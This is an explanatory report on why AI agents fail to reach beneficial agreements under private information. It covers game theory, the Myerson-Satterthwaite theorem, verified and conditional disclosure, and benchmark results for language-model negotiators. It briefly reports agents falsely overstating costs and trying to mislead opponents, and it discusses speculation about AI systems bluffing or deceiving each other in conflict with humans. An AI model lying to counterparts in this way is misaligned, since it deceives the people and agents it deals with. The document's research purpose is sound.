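# Bargaining failures between AI agents under private information

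## The problem: hidden values, hidden strength and failed agreements

A bargaining failure happens when two parties miss a deal, reach it only after a wasteful delay, or fight, although some agreement would have been better for both. Suppose one AI agent is buying a used machine for a firm, and another is selling it for a second firm. The buyer's firm would pay up to 80, and the seller's firm would accept 50 or more. Any price between those limits would leave both firms better off. But the seller's agent doesn't know the buyer's limit. It guesses that the machine is worth 90 to the buyer and holds out for 85, so no sale happens.

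The 80 and the 50 are reservation prices, the most a buyer will pay and the least a seller will accept. The difference, 30, is the gains from trade, also called the surplus. Each reservation price here is private information, which one party knows and the other does not. Costs, military strength and outside options (what a party can get if the talks collapse) are often private too. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off. Walking away is not efficient, but a sale at any price from 50 to 80 is, because the price only divides the 30 between the firms. An agent that sold the machine for 45 would make a different error, a loss-making deal, which leaves one party worse off than no deal.

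Humans miss good deals fairly often. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, a study of wholesale used-car auctions, estimates that 17–24% of the pairs who negotiate fail to agree on a sale that would have benefited both, which wastes 12–23% of the possible surplus. Hidden values explain only part of this loss, because the real bargaining was less efficient than hidden values alone would make it.

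*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists the same problem among the risks of many AI agents dealing with one another. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) counts any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources as bargaining, not just haggling over prices. Its examples range from algorithmic trading and lawsuits to diplomacy between national AI projects.

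### Why a sensible seller loses half the deals

A tougher demand yields more if the other side accepts it, but the other side is more likely to refuse it. Most of the theory follows from this trade-off, and a small example shows how large the resulting losses can be.

A seller's agent has a cost of 0 and may name one price, which the buyer can take or leave. All the seller knows about the buyer's value is that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Practically every sale would benefit both sides, and the gains from trade average 50. At a price $p$ the buyer accepts if its value is at least $p$, so the seller's expected profit is

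$$p \cdot \frac{100-p}{100}.$$

| Price asked | Chance of acceptance | Seller's expected profit | Expected gains realized (out of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 30 | 70% | 21 | 45.5 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 70 | 30% | 21 | 25.5 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 | 9.5 |

Raising the price from 30 to 31 earns the seller 1 more from the 69% of buyers who still accept and loses 30 from the 1% who no longer do, so the seller gains overall. Raising it from 50 to 51 earns 0.49 on average and loses 0.50, so the best price is 50. At that price, every buyer with a value below 50 refuses, and half the beneficial deals fail. These are the deals with the smaller gains, so only a quarter of the expected gains is lost, and 37.5 out of 50 is realized.

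Neither side in this example has made a mistake. A smarter seller with the same information about the buyer would still ask 50. A seller that knew the buyer's exact value would ask slightly less than that and never lose a sale, but the buyer would then gain almost nothing, so the buyer has a reason to hide or understate its value. Sellers likewise have a reason to overstate their costs, and AI agents sometimes do. In one negotiation in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), an agent rejected a price of 23.3, falsely claiming that its cost was higher.

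Offering a lower price after a refusal would let the seller rescue some of the lost deals. But a buyer that expects the discount will wait for it, even if its value is 90, and waiting reduces the gains from a deal. The AI agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) almost always reached agreement in the end, but delay wasted 21–34% of the achievable surplus.

### When the alternative to a deal is a fight

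The same trade-off can lead to war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts with two parties dividing $100. Either can instead force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, because fighting uses up resources, both sides will prefer some peaceful division to a fight, provided that they can divide the thing in dispute finely enough and don't like gambling for its own sake.

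Fearon finds two main reasons why rational parties would fight. One is that a party may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain, which can cause war even when no information is hidden. The other is that parties have private information and a reason to misrepresent it.

The model in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011), used here with made-up numbers, illustrates how private information can cause bargaining to fail. One country, the holder, controls a territory worth 1. Another, the challenger, has none of it and wants a share. If they fight, each side loses 0.1 whoever wins. The challenger wins a war with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, and only the challenger knows which it is. The holder makes a single offer, and if the challenger refuses, they fight.

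A weak challenger expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from war, so it accepts any share of at least 0.2. A strong challenger expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and accepts nothing less. If the holder offers 0.6, it gets peace for certain and keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 against a weak challenger, but a strong one goes to war, which leaves the holder with an expected 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Write $w$ for the probability that the challenger is weak, as the holder sees it. The low offer is better when

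$$0.8w + 0.2(1-w) > 0.4, \quad \text{that is, when } w > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

If the holder thinks the challenger has more than a 1/3 chance of being weak, it offers 0.2, and a strong challenger fights. Both sides would have done better had the challenger received any share between 0.6 and 0.8. Larger losses from war help only somewhat. If each side lost 0.2 by fighting, the threshold would rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

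One objection is that once the challenger refuses 0.2, the holder knows it faces a strong opponent and would much rather concede 0.6 than fight. Fey and Ramsay argued in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that mutual optimism can't cause war between rational parties if war happens only when both sides prefer it to a settlement. On their view, the war in a model like this one comes from a rule that prevents further negotiation after the refusal.

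Slantchev and Tarar give two replies. First, with three possible levels of strength instead of two, a refusal rules out only the weakest opponent, so the holder may rationally try another offer that is too low for the strongest. Second, if the holder could always stop a war by reopening talks, it would make unacceptable offers forever and keep all the territory. The challenger's refusal can therefore win concessions only if it carries some risk of war.

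The second reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on how many levels of strength there are. But Slantchev and Tarar accept that the risky low offer is a firm prediction only when one side has all the bargaining power. When power is more evenly spread, the same hidden information can also lead to outcomes in which nobody gambles.

### Disagreeing about strength and hiding it

Two sides can go to war just because they have different estimates of who would win, even if neither lies. If both parties in the $100 example are sure they would win, each values the fight at $80, and no split of the $100 can give both that much.

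Fearon doesn't accept this as a full explanation, though. Two fully rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one of them must know something the other doesn't. They could then resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, so a full explanation also has to cover why they don't.

Often they don't, because they would get a worse deal by being honest. In the territory example, a weak challenger that persuaded the holder it was strong would get 0.6 instead of 0.2. So every challenger will say it is strong, and the holder learns nothing from hearing it. Fearon proves a more general version of this: when talk carries no penalty, it doesn't change the risk of war. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German leaders had expected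 "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and gave the warning little weight. Mobilizing troops is more convincing than talk, because a country that doesn't mean to fight would hesitate to do it, but it convinces partly by making war more likely.

An agent can benefit from hiding its strength as well as from exaggerating it, since an opponent that learns of a plan can prepare for it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, so they refused to make real concessions. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, and its chief of staff put its chances at fifty-fifty.

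Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, argues that information failures would be especially likely between humans and AI systems with conflicting goals and roughly human-level power. Much of the argument is about how hard it is to estimate an AI system's strength. Scores on multiple-choice tests don't show how likely a system is to win a conflict. Humans have never fought a war against AI systems, and such a war might be mostly digital, over information and control of networks. Developers also have little insight into how a trained system will pursue its goals, and its behavior can change in unfamiliar settings.

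Goldstein recognizes that that alone doesn't produce a war, because both sides might find the outcome equally hard to predict and still agree on the odds. Goldstein suggests three reasons they might disagree. AI systems and humans may draw different conclusions from the same data. Humans may be overconfident because many of them can't imagine AI as anything but docile. Either side may also bluff, which would be more effective than usual because there is so much uncertainty to exploit.

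Only the bluffing is deliberate concealment. Different reasoning and overconfidence would cause disagreement even if nobody hid anything. By Fearon's standard they are limits of rationality, so they fit a little awkwardly with Goldstein's assumption that both sides act more or less rationally. Such disagreement could still occur, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* describes how it might arise even between two AI systems. Their starting beliefs could depend on accidents of training, such as which opponents each one trained against, so one system could make a serious threat that the other takes for a bluff.

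### What greater capability would and wouldn't change

Hammond and colleagues write that an agent may be uncertain about how much others value the possible agreements, what their outside options are, and what they believe about others. An uncertain agent has to weigh better terms against the risk of refusal, and sometimes the agents' demands turn out to be incompatible. The damage ranges from lost trade to avoidable conflict. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no trading rules can prevent lost trade in general. These failures come from incentives rather than a lack of ability, so Hammond and colleagues conclude that general advances in AI may not solve them by default.

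The pricing example supports them up to a point, since a more intelligent seller with the same information would still do best to charge 50. But greater capability could change that information in ways humans can't. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests that advanced AI systems might make copies of themselves and let the other side inspect the copies, which would report back only what the two sides need to reach a bargain.

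Clifton also gives reasons why it might not happen in time. AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect one another. A developer in a close race may not want to take the time to build a more transparent system. And a very complex system's willingness to fight may be too hard to summarize or verify. So the claim is best read as a warning against waiting for the problem to go away, which leaves open whether AI could solve the problem with deliberate effort.

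Hammond and colleagues propose two directions for that effort. One is individual information revelation, which means giving agents ways to disclose private information and prove that it is true. This could include conditional disclosure, where an agent reveals something only if the other side is committed to an agreed response. AI systems may be better suited to this than people because they consist of code that another machine can read, and because cryptography and interpretability tools (methods for examining a system's inner workings) could help check the disclosures.

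The other direction is information design, which means choosing what each party learns, and in how much detail, to improve the outcome. It is hard to do well with many parties, but it can help both sides in the pricing example. Say a trusted third party tells the seller only whether the buyer's value is above or below 50. If it is above, the seller's best price is 50, and every such buyer accepts. If it is below, the best price is 25, and half of those buyers accept. The share of beneficial deals that fail drops from a half to a quarter, and the realized gains rise from 37.5 to about 46.9 out of 50. The seller's expected profit rises from 25 to 31.25, and the buyer's expected gain from 12.5 to about 15.6. The third party must know the true category, though, because a buyer with a value of 80 that could report its own category would say "below 50" and pay 25.

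## What can be proved: the limits of reports and the promise of verified disclosure

The seller in the pricing example lost half of its beneficial deals because it chose the price that suited it best. If only the buyer's value is private, a rule that fixes the price at the seller's cost saves all of those deals. When both sides have private information, no set of rules can, in general, save every beneficial deal.

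Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for one buyer and one seller bargaining over a single item. Call the buyer's reservation price $v$, for value, and the seller's $c$, for cost. Each party knows its own number and treats the other's as a random draw. The theorem assumes that the two draws are independent and that each number could fall anywhere in a continuous range. The ranges must overlap, so that nobody can be sure beforehand whether a deal makes sense. Both parties care only about their average gain in money, and no outsider puts money in. Under these conditions no mechanism (any set of rules that turns what the parties say or do into an outcome and payments) can be all of the following:

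- efficient, so that the item changes hands whenever $v$ is above $c$ and stays put whenever $v$ is below $c$;
- incentive compatible, so that neither party has a reason to misreport its number;
- individually rational, so that each party, knowing its own number, expects to do at least as well as by refusing to take part.

Individual rationality requires only that a party not expect to lose on average, so the party can still lose on a particular deal.

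### Why a longer conversation doesn't help

The theorem assumes incentive compatibility, but it also applies to negotiations where nobody expects full honesty, because of a result that economists call the revelation principle. It therefore covers negotiations in which two AI agents can exchange thousands of messages, bluff, and concede in stages.

When two agents negotiate using equilibrium strategies, neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. A mediator who knows both strategies could replace the agents. Each firm would tell the mediator its reservation price in confidence, and the mediator would work out what each agent would have said and done with that price, bluffs included, and impose the resulting deal or breakdown. If a buyer with a value of 80 could gain by telling the mediator 60, its agent could have gained in the original negotiation by bargaining as though the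 value were 60, so its strategy would not have been an equilibrium strategy. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium with the mediator, and it leads to the same outcomes as the original negotiation. This means that an efficient negotiation that both sides joined willingly would give an efficient, incentive compatible and individually rational mechanism, which the theorem rules out.

The argument depends on equilibrium. Two agents that always stated their true numbers, whatever their incentives, could trade at the midpoint and complete every deal that benefits both sides. But their owners would be tempted to replace them with agents that misstate their numbers. If both numbers are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a buyer facing an honest seller earns a third more on average by bidding two-thirds of its value than by bidding all of it.

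Agents may also misjudge each other's strategies, as current AI systems surely do at times. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, finds that the revelation principle fails for bargainers who reason only a limited number of steps about each other. Even so, Rubbini (2023), in *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, extends the impossibility theorem to a broad class of models in which agents hold mistaken expectations, provided that the rules have to produce the efficient outcome under every expectation the model allows. The exceptions include models in which agents fail to notice that they could profit by pretending to have a different value.

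### Where the money runs out

The proof is easiest to see when $v$ and $c$ are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Half of all pairings can then gain from trade. If the other half count as zero, the expected gain is 1/6.

The price the buyer pays can't depend on its own report, or it would shade that report downward. To make truthful reporting best for the buyer whatever the seller reports, the buyer must also want the item exactly when $v$ is above $c$, so the price must be $c$. By the same reasoning, the seller must receive $v$. With a value of 0.8 and a cost of 0.5, the buyer pays 0.5 and the seller receives 0.8, leaving a deficit of 0.3 that someone else must cover. Each party collects the whole surplus, so the rule pays out twice what the trade creates. The expected deficit is 1/6, equal to the expected gains from trade.

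A subtler payment rule might make honesty best only on average, but it can't close the gap. Under efficient trade a buyer with value $v$ gets the item with probability $v$. A buyer whose value is higher by a small amount $\Delta$ could pose as that buyer, make the same payments and come out ahead by an extra $\Delta v$. To stay honest it must expect at least that much more, so the buyer's expected gain has to grow at the rate $v$. Starting from zero for the lowest value, that makes $v^2/2$, and averaging over all buyers gives

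$$\int_0^1 \frac{v^2}{2}\,dv = \frac{1}{6}.$$

The seller needs the same amount. Core2Learn's *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* states that the gains from trade cover only half of what it would cost to make both sides honest.

For other ranges, Myerson and Satterthwaite give a formula for the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible. It multiplies the chance that the seller's cost is below a price $t$ by the chance that the buyer's value is above $t$, then adds up the results for every $t$ in the overlap between the ranges. The total is positive whenever the ranges overlap, so the theorem doesn't depend on the uniform example.

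### How much the best rules can save

In the uniform case, a simple sealed-offer rule gets as close to efficiency as any rule can. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studied this rule, in which buyer and seller each name a price simultaneously. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise, they don't trade.

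Both sides shade their offers. In the equilibrium where offers are straight-line functions of the true numbers, the seller asks $\tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}$ and the buyer bids $\tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}$. A seller with a cost of 0.3 asks 0.45. A buyer with a value of 0.6 bids about 0.48, and they trade. A buyer with a value of 0.5 bids about 0.42, and a surplus of 0.2 goes to waste. In general the bid reaches the ask only when

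$$v - c \ge \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

| | Efficient trade | Split-the-difference equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all pairings that trade | 1/2 | 9/32 (about 28%) |
| Expected gains realized | 1/6 (about 0.167) | 9/64 (about 0.141) |

The rule loses 44% of the beneficial deals but only 16% of the value, because every lost deal was worth less than 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game has higher expected gains in this case. The rule doesn't guarantee these gains, though. If sellers always ask 1 and buyers always bid 0, nobody trades, and neither side can gain by changing its offer alone.

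The 84% figure is also specific to the uniform case. For bargaining in general, *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026) proves that the best feasible mechanism always secures at least half of the efficient gains. The best earlier guarantees were much weaker, and the first of them, from 2022, was about an eighth. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) extends the one-half guarantee to a general class of more complicated two-sided markets. No higher general guarantee is possible, because for some distributions of values even the best feasible mechanism loses almost half of the gains.

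### Ways around the theorem

Efficient trade may be possible when any one of the theorem's assumptions fails. If every possible buyer's value is above every possible seller's cost, a fixed price between the two ranges completes every deal. Gaps within the ranges can also help. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4, the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 is efficient. It stops being efficient if the numbers in between have even a small chance of occurring.

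The two sides can also avoid bargaining failure if their private values are correlated, meaning that each value helps to predict the other. The rules can then attach a side bet to every report, designed so that, on average, honest parties break even and liars lose. McAfee and Reny developed this idea in 1992. If the correlation is weak, the bets may have to be very large, which makes the method less practical.

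An outside subsidy also works, but it's expensive. In the uniform case, the outsider would have to pay 1/6 to raise the realized gains from 9/64 to 1/6, an improvement of only about 0.026. The rest of the subsidy goes to the traders.

For firms that deal with each other repeatedly, the most relevant way to avoid bargaining failure is probably to agree on the rules before either firm learns its private valuation. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet designed mechanisms that are efficient and need no outside money, but a party that already knows its valuation may expect to lose by taking part. Before the parties learn their valuations, both can expect to gain, so both may sign. The agreement must then bind them even if their valuations turn out to be unfavorable.

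Ownership also affects whether bargaining can be efficient. Lecture notes from Ohio State University work through a case in which two parties each own half of an item. Both report a value, and whoever reports more buys the other half for a third of its own report. Since neither knows whether it will end up buying or selling, the temptation to understate cancels the temptation to overstate, and the outcome is efficient. The loss per trader also shrinks toward zero when a market has many buyers and sellers. This helps AI agents trading standard goods, but not two parties in a dispute that only they can settle.

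### Proving instead of claiming

All of this assumes that a party can only claim to have a certain value or strength. But a party can prove some private information, for example by opening its books or letting inspectors count its tanks. With such verifiable disclosure, a party can still stay silent, but it can't lie about its value or strength.

When a party can prove what it knows, its silence may also reveal information. Suppose a challenger's chance of winning a war is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, each equally likely, and the other side concedes more the stronger it thinks the challenger is. If every challenger stays silent, the estimate is 0.5, so a challenger with 0.7 gains by proving its strength. The remaining challengers average 0.4, so one with 0.5 gains by proving its strength too. Only a challenger with 0.3 then stays silent, and its silence reveals as much as an inspection would. Grossman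 and Milgrom each published versions of this unravelling argument in 1981. Where the argument works, the possibility of proof removes the uncertainty without specially designed rules.

It fails if a party might be silent for some reason other than weakness, for instance when the other side can't tell whether the party can prove its strength. It also fails if disclosure costs more than it brings in. A buyer in the pricing example gains almost nothing by proving its value, so even a small fee would stop it from disclosing.

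The proof may also expose information that the other side can exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends Slantchev and Tarar's territory example by giving the challenger a weak point in one of two places, without the holder knowing which. Inspectors who assess the army will also find the weak point. In a made-up example, if the holder launches a surprise attack on the right place, it gains 0.1 and the challenger loses 0.15. If it attacks the wrong place, the holder loses 0.2. Guessing would lose the holder 0.05 on average, so it doesn't launch a surprise attack without an inspection.

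A strong challenger that accepts inspection gets an offer of 0.6 and then suffers the attack, which leaves it with 0.45. It expects 0.6 if it refuses inspection and fights, so it refuses. If the holder thinks the challenger is likely enough to be weak, it makes its low offer and they fight, even though the challenger could have proved its strength. A promise not to attack wouldn't help by itself, because the holder would gain by breaking it once it knew the location.

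### Disclosure that depends on the other side's commitment

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure as a remedy. In their model, each party learns its private information and then submits a device, which represents a binding commitment. The device determines how the party will act and whether the party will disclose its information, and both can depend on the devices the other parties submit.

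In the territory example, the challenger's device could open the army to inspection only if the holder's device rules out the surprise attack and commits to giving 0.2 to a weak challenger and 0.65 to a strong one. If the holder submits anything else, the challenger reveals nothing and fights. A strong challenger now gets 0.65 instead of 0.6. The holder keeps 0.35 against a strong challenger, instead of the 0.2 it would get from a war, and still keeps 0.8 against a weak one.

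If the holder had to rely on reports, this schedule would fail, because every weak challenger would claim to be strong and collect 0.65. That is why an earlier theorem by Forges (2013), about devices that can commit but can't verify, applies only to incentive compatible outcomes. With verification, a weak challenger can't pass as strong, so the incentive compatibility condition drops out, and with it the conflict behind the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem. A buyer and seller who can prove $v$ and $c$ could commit to trade at the midpoint whenever $v$ exceeds $c$, without anyone paying them extra to be honest.

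The general result is what game theorists call a folk theorem, a proof that a very wide set of outcomes can occur in equilibrium. Here the set includes every feasible outcome that gives each party, whatever its private information, at least what it could expect if the others did their worst to it while keeping their own information hidden. Any efficient outcome that meets this condition can therefore occur in equilibrium. All parties disclose their information and do their part to produce the outcome, and if one deviates, the others withhold their information from it and punish it.

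Conditional disclosure risks being circular, since A discloses if B does and B discloses if A does. The abstract devices avoid this by checking whether the other device is the exact one they expect, so they fail against a different device that would behave identically. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also give a version for computer programs that can read and run each other's code, based on an idea from Oesterheld (2019). With a small probability $\varepsilon$, each program discloses and cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and cooperates if that program does.

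A simulation may contain a further simulation, but sooner or later the unconditional step ends the chain. The programs read a shared random signal so that they take this step together. The price is a small opening for exploitation. A party that deviates can gain at most

$$u\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right),$$

where $u$ is the largest payoff in the game. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ that is about 2% of $u$. The programs may also occasionally punish a counterpart that would have cooperated.

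### What it would take in practice

DiGiovanni and Clifton present the framework as an ideal and say that neither today's institutions nor AI systems have the transparency and commitment abilities it needs.

Verified disclosure works only for private information that can be checked. A count of missiles can be, but a reservation price often can't. An AI purchasing agent could prove that its instructions set a limit of 60, but that wouldn't prove that the firm would refuse to pay 80, because the firm may have written a false limit into the instructions so that the agent could show it to the seller.

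Commitments must hold after disclosure, when one side has learned something it would like to use. They must also hold when a punishment is due, even if carrying it out hurts the punisher. Smart contracts, which execute automatically, might enforce a payment, but it's much harder to see what would hold a state to a promise not to attack a weak point it has just discovered.

Even with perfect proof and commitment, the parties must still choose among many equilibria. If the buyer's device in the machine sale is set to trade only at 55 and the seller's only at 75, each classifies the other as a deviator. The sale falls through, and the surplus is lost even though no information is hidden. The folk theorem also permits inefficient equilibria. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that the parties would need to coordinate on a target, or be flexible about it, especially where several outcomes are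 arguably fair. Developers might also have to coordinate, since independently trained neural networks may not be able to read each other's commitments.

The hardest thing to prove may be that the code a party shows is the code that actually runs. Showing the code also creates a problem, because the other side might read private information from it. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a more careful version of the inspection by copies that Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni proposed in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* Both agents put copies of themselves into a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code but can't act outside the box, and they report back only the actions and disclosures that the devices select. If a copy tries to pass on anything a device has withheld, the box deletes its contents.

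The box protects secrets, but it doesn't show that a copy is genuine. When a reader of the original proposal asked how anyone would detect a fake, one author agreed that the optimistic case can gloss over this problem. The author knew of no paper on agents reading each other's code that really dealt with it. Highly capable systems might find a method that humans can't foresee, but they might equally find new ways to deceive each other, and the author didn't know which ability would grow faster.

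Direct access to the machine an agent runs on would be better evidence than a copy, though other versions of the agent could exist elsewhere. A third party that both sides trust could host both agents and certify their code, but DiGiovanni and Clifton designed conditional disclosure largely for situations in which no such third party exists.

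## How AI agents bargain when information stays hidden: experiments and a market trial

In most experiments with AI negotiators, the agents can talk and make offers but can't prove anything about how much they value the items. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, found that an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a score as the reward) reached agreement with humans 67.3% of the time, compared with 76.5% for an agent that only imitated human negotiators. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, built NegotiationArena, an early benchmark for language models that includes haggling between a buyer and a seller with private values.

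### Five models and 600 listings

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five models. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 product listings. In 400 listings, the buyer's reservation price was above the seller's, so a deal could benefit both. In the other 200, any deal would have lost money for at least one side, so the right result was no deal.

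The seller posts a price, the buyer responds, and the two take turns for up to ten rounds. Agents make binding offers through one command and send messages through another, so a program can tell an offer from a mention of a price and calculate each side's gain without interpreting the conversation.

The table covers the 400 listings with gains from trade. The surplus shares count only the deals that closed.

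| Model | Deals closed as buyer | Deals closed as seller | Surplus share as buyer | Surplus share as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 95.6% | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 94% | about 92% | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4% | 94.9% | 24.3% | 57.6% |

Overall, the agents closed about 94% of the beneficial deals and missed roughly 600 out of 10,000.

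o3 closed the most deals in both roles, even though as a seller it opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. In the earlier pricing example, the seller had only one offer, so too high a price ended the sale. Here a seller has ten rounds and loses nothing by waiting, so it can start high and come down. o3 came down faster than any other seller, giving up 55% of its remaining margin per round. Bergemann and colleagues describe this as price discrimination, because the seller uses successive offers to find out how much each buyer will pay.

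The expected trade-off appears among sellers that were slow to concede. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up only 43% of its remaining margin per round and had the lowest deal rate of the five sellers. Conceding quickly didn't help either. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but it also ended talks earliest and lost the most deals. These are correlations across only five models, so some other difference between the models could explain them.

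o3's toughness also had a cost that deal rates hide. On the 200 listings where no deal could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 accepted a price below its own limit in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3 as the buyer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. The average over all five sellers was 5.0%. When o3 faced itself, this never happened.

Newer models have since superseded all five. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, against a programmed counterpart. Apart from the much older GPT-4o-mini, which closed 52.2%, the models closed between 95% and 99.9% of the beneficial deals. They almost never made a deal when none could benefit both sides.

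However, a crude rule that gives up 30% of its remaining room with each offer also closed 99.9%. The programmed counterpart usually moves toward its own limit every round, so almost any agent that keeps negotiating will get a deal. The models' shares of the surplus varied much more, from 52% to 69% (again excluding GPT-4o-mini), compared with 39% for the crude rule.

Zhang and colleagues also tested why the agents earned less than a computed near-optimal strategy. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the best estimate of the counterpart's hidden traits that the evidence allowed closed only 1% of the gap, while revealing the actual traits closed all of it. They conclude that stronger agents mainly struggle to decide what to do when good inference still leaves them uncertain.

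### When agents agree, but late

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* tests a more complex deal in 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller can make a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for 60. Demand will average either 80 units or 40, and only the buyer knows which. The two bargain over a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and the deal loses value with each round. The researchers compared the results with the game's equilibrium.

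| | AI agents | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible surplus, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of possible surplus, counting delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

Failed deals account for only about 1.1 percentage points of the lost surplus, and poor terms in otherwise sound deals account for about 2.9 points. Delay accounts for far more than either.

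Part of the delay comes from the AI sellers' opening offers. In equilibrium, a seller that moves first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts. A low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer, so the reply reveals the buyer's demand. The AI sellers instead proposed about 60 units on average, which is halfway between the two demand levels and suits neither buyer.

The 66.2% figure depends heavily on how much value a deal loses each round. If each round cuts a deal's value to 70%, a deal in the third round is worth 49% of the same deal in the first. But AI agents can finish a round in seconds, and a firm would rarely lose 30% of a contract's value in that time. The researchers therefore treat the figure as a stress test for expensive delays, not as an estimate of what firms would lose. The figure would be more realistic where a person has to approve every offer.

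In this game, more capable models made fewer errors but were no faster. Negotiations ended in a loss-making deal 19.2% of the time for the weakest tier of models, 0.6% for the middle tier and 0.0% for the strongest. Two older models that don't reason step by step before answering made nearly all of these deals, usually because a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. The strongest tier also captured more surplus before counting delay, 98.9% against 91.0% for the weakest. But it took half a round longer on average, and both tiers captured about 65% once delay is counted.

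### Why high deal rates don't refute the theorem

In the uniform example of the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, the best possible rules realize 84% of the gains and complete only 56% of the beneficial deals. AI agents that close 94% or 99% don't contradict this limit, because the experiments differ from the example in ways that make agreement easier.

The most important difference is in the value ranges. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, trade is worthwhile whether demand is high or low, and every negotiation ends in agreement in equilibrium. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations, slightly less than theory predicts.

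In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, haggle over groceries using a repeated version of Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-offer rule. The models closed between 97.5% and 100% of the deals. For a kilogram of rice, however, the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10, the buyer's is between $2.10 and $3.00, and the agents know these ranges. A price of $2.10 is acceptable to every possible buyer and seller, so the theorem doesn't apply.

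Bergemann and colleagues used overlapping ranges, so some loss is unavoidable, but it can be much smaller than in the uniform example. They drew the seller's limit from between 60% and 90% of the item's lowest past price, and the buyer's limit from between 40% of that price and slightly above the highest past price.

Take an item whose price has ranged from 100 to 200. The seller's limit is between 60 and 90, and the buyer's is between 40 and 210. Suppose an outsider simply fixes the price at 90. Every seller accepts, and so does every buyer whose limit is at least 90. Since neither side can influence the price, neither has any reason to lie. The share of beneficial deals that go through is

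$$\frac{210-90}{210-75} \approx 89\%,$$

where 75 is the seller's average limit. The failed deals are again the small ones, so this rule realizes about 98% of the possible surplus. If the item's price has only ranged from 100 to 120, the same rule completes 68% of the beneficial deals and realizes 87% of the surplus. Compared with these figures, a 94% deal rate is good, but it is much less surprising than it looks next to 56%.

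Bergemann and colleagues also gave the agents written advice on how to open, when to concede and when to leave, along with a tool for looking up an item's past prices. Because the hidden limits were tied to those prices, an agent that used the tool could better estimate what the other side might accept.

The theorem is also about equilibrium, and these agents weren't in one, because a firm buying through Gemini 2.5 Flash could have gotten more deals and better prices by switching to o3.

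The grocery experiment gives an even clearer sign of this. In some negotiations, Miceli-Barone and colleagues told one agent both limits and left the other to guess. In theory, the informed agent should take most of the surplus, but informed sellers got only 28–42% and informed buyers 32–37%, because they drifted toward their less-informed opponents' ambitious opening offers. The informed agents also tried to mislead their opponents, but this didn't get them better prices. The deal rate may therefore be high partly because agents give away more than they need to, and their owners have an obvious reason to train them not to.

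### Would tougher training lower deal rates?

Bergemann and colleagues found that training can raise or lower deal rates. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in two stages. In the first, the models learned to imitate transcripts of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, bargaining with itself. This roughly doubled their share of the surplus in the deals they made, but in most cases they closed fewer deals. When Qwen3-14B sold to GPT-4.1, its deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%.

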